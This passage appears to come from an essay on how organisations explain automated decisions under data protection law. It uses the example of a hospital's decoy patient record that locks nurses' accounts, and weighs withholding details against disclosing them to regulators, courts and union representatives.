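Sometimes the reason for a decision is itself the secret. For example, a hospital might create a record for a fictitious patient and lock any account that opens it. If the hospital told a locked-out nurse which record this was, the trap might never catch anyone else. It could tell the nurse only that they had opened a record without a work reason, and show the regulator the rest. But the nurse could hardly dispute such a vague reason, so the hospital should identify the record if it wants to use the incident in a disciplinary case.

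If the hospital suspects a stolen password, it may need to explain in person why it locked the nurse's account, because an intruder might be reading the nurse's email. It should leave patient details that the nurse has no reason to know, such as a home address, out of the explanation. It can usually omit the privacy officer's name, but if it claims the officer made the decision, it should give the officer's role and say whether the officer had the power to reverse the lock.

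The hospital decides what to withhold when it answers the request. If the nurse objects, the data protection authority or a court decides. California's rules, by contrast, let a business leave out details that would compromise security, and the business doesn't have to show them to anyone first.

### Reasons for the nurse and details for the regulator

Layered disclosure gives the person the reasons and the regulator the full details. This protects secrets while still letting someone check whether the explanation is true. A regulator with access to the tool could rerun the nurse's session and compare the result with the notice. CK needed this kind of check after receiving a contradictory score.

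The main weakness is delay. Mekić first asked for his data in October 2023 and was still in court two and a half years later, over a restriction that had lasted five days. A nurse facing dismissal can't wait that long. Edwards and Veale pointed out that many regulators also lack money and technical staff. A hospital could therefore withhold too much and rely on most employees not to complain. Daily penalties like those in Mekić's case discourage this, but only after someone has gone to court.

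The hospital could reduce the delay by showing the sensitive details in confidence to the nurse's lawyer or union representative. EU law has a similar arrangement for lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, in which courts can limit who sees the documents but must give access to at least one person from each side and that side's lawyer. The Court of Justice did not require such an arrangement for explanations of automated decisions.

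Confidential access should supplement the ordinary explanation, not replace it. If nurses had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn why their accounts had locked, they could not compare cases and might never notice that the tool kept flagging people from the same community.

Whoever reviews the case will need to know why the hospital withheld each item. ICTRecht advises controllers to keep a record of the concrete risk behind every redaction, rather than wait until they are in court to work it out. The hospital could start this record before it turns on the automatic lock, and ask the vendor to explain in writing what harm would follow if the nurse learned each detail the vendor wants to keep secret.
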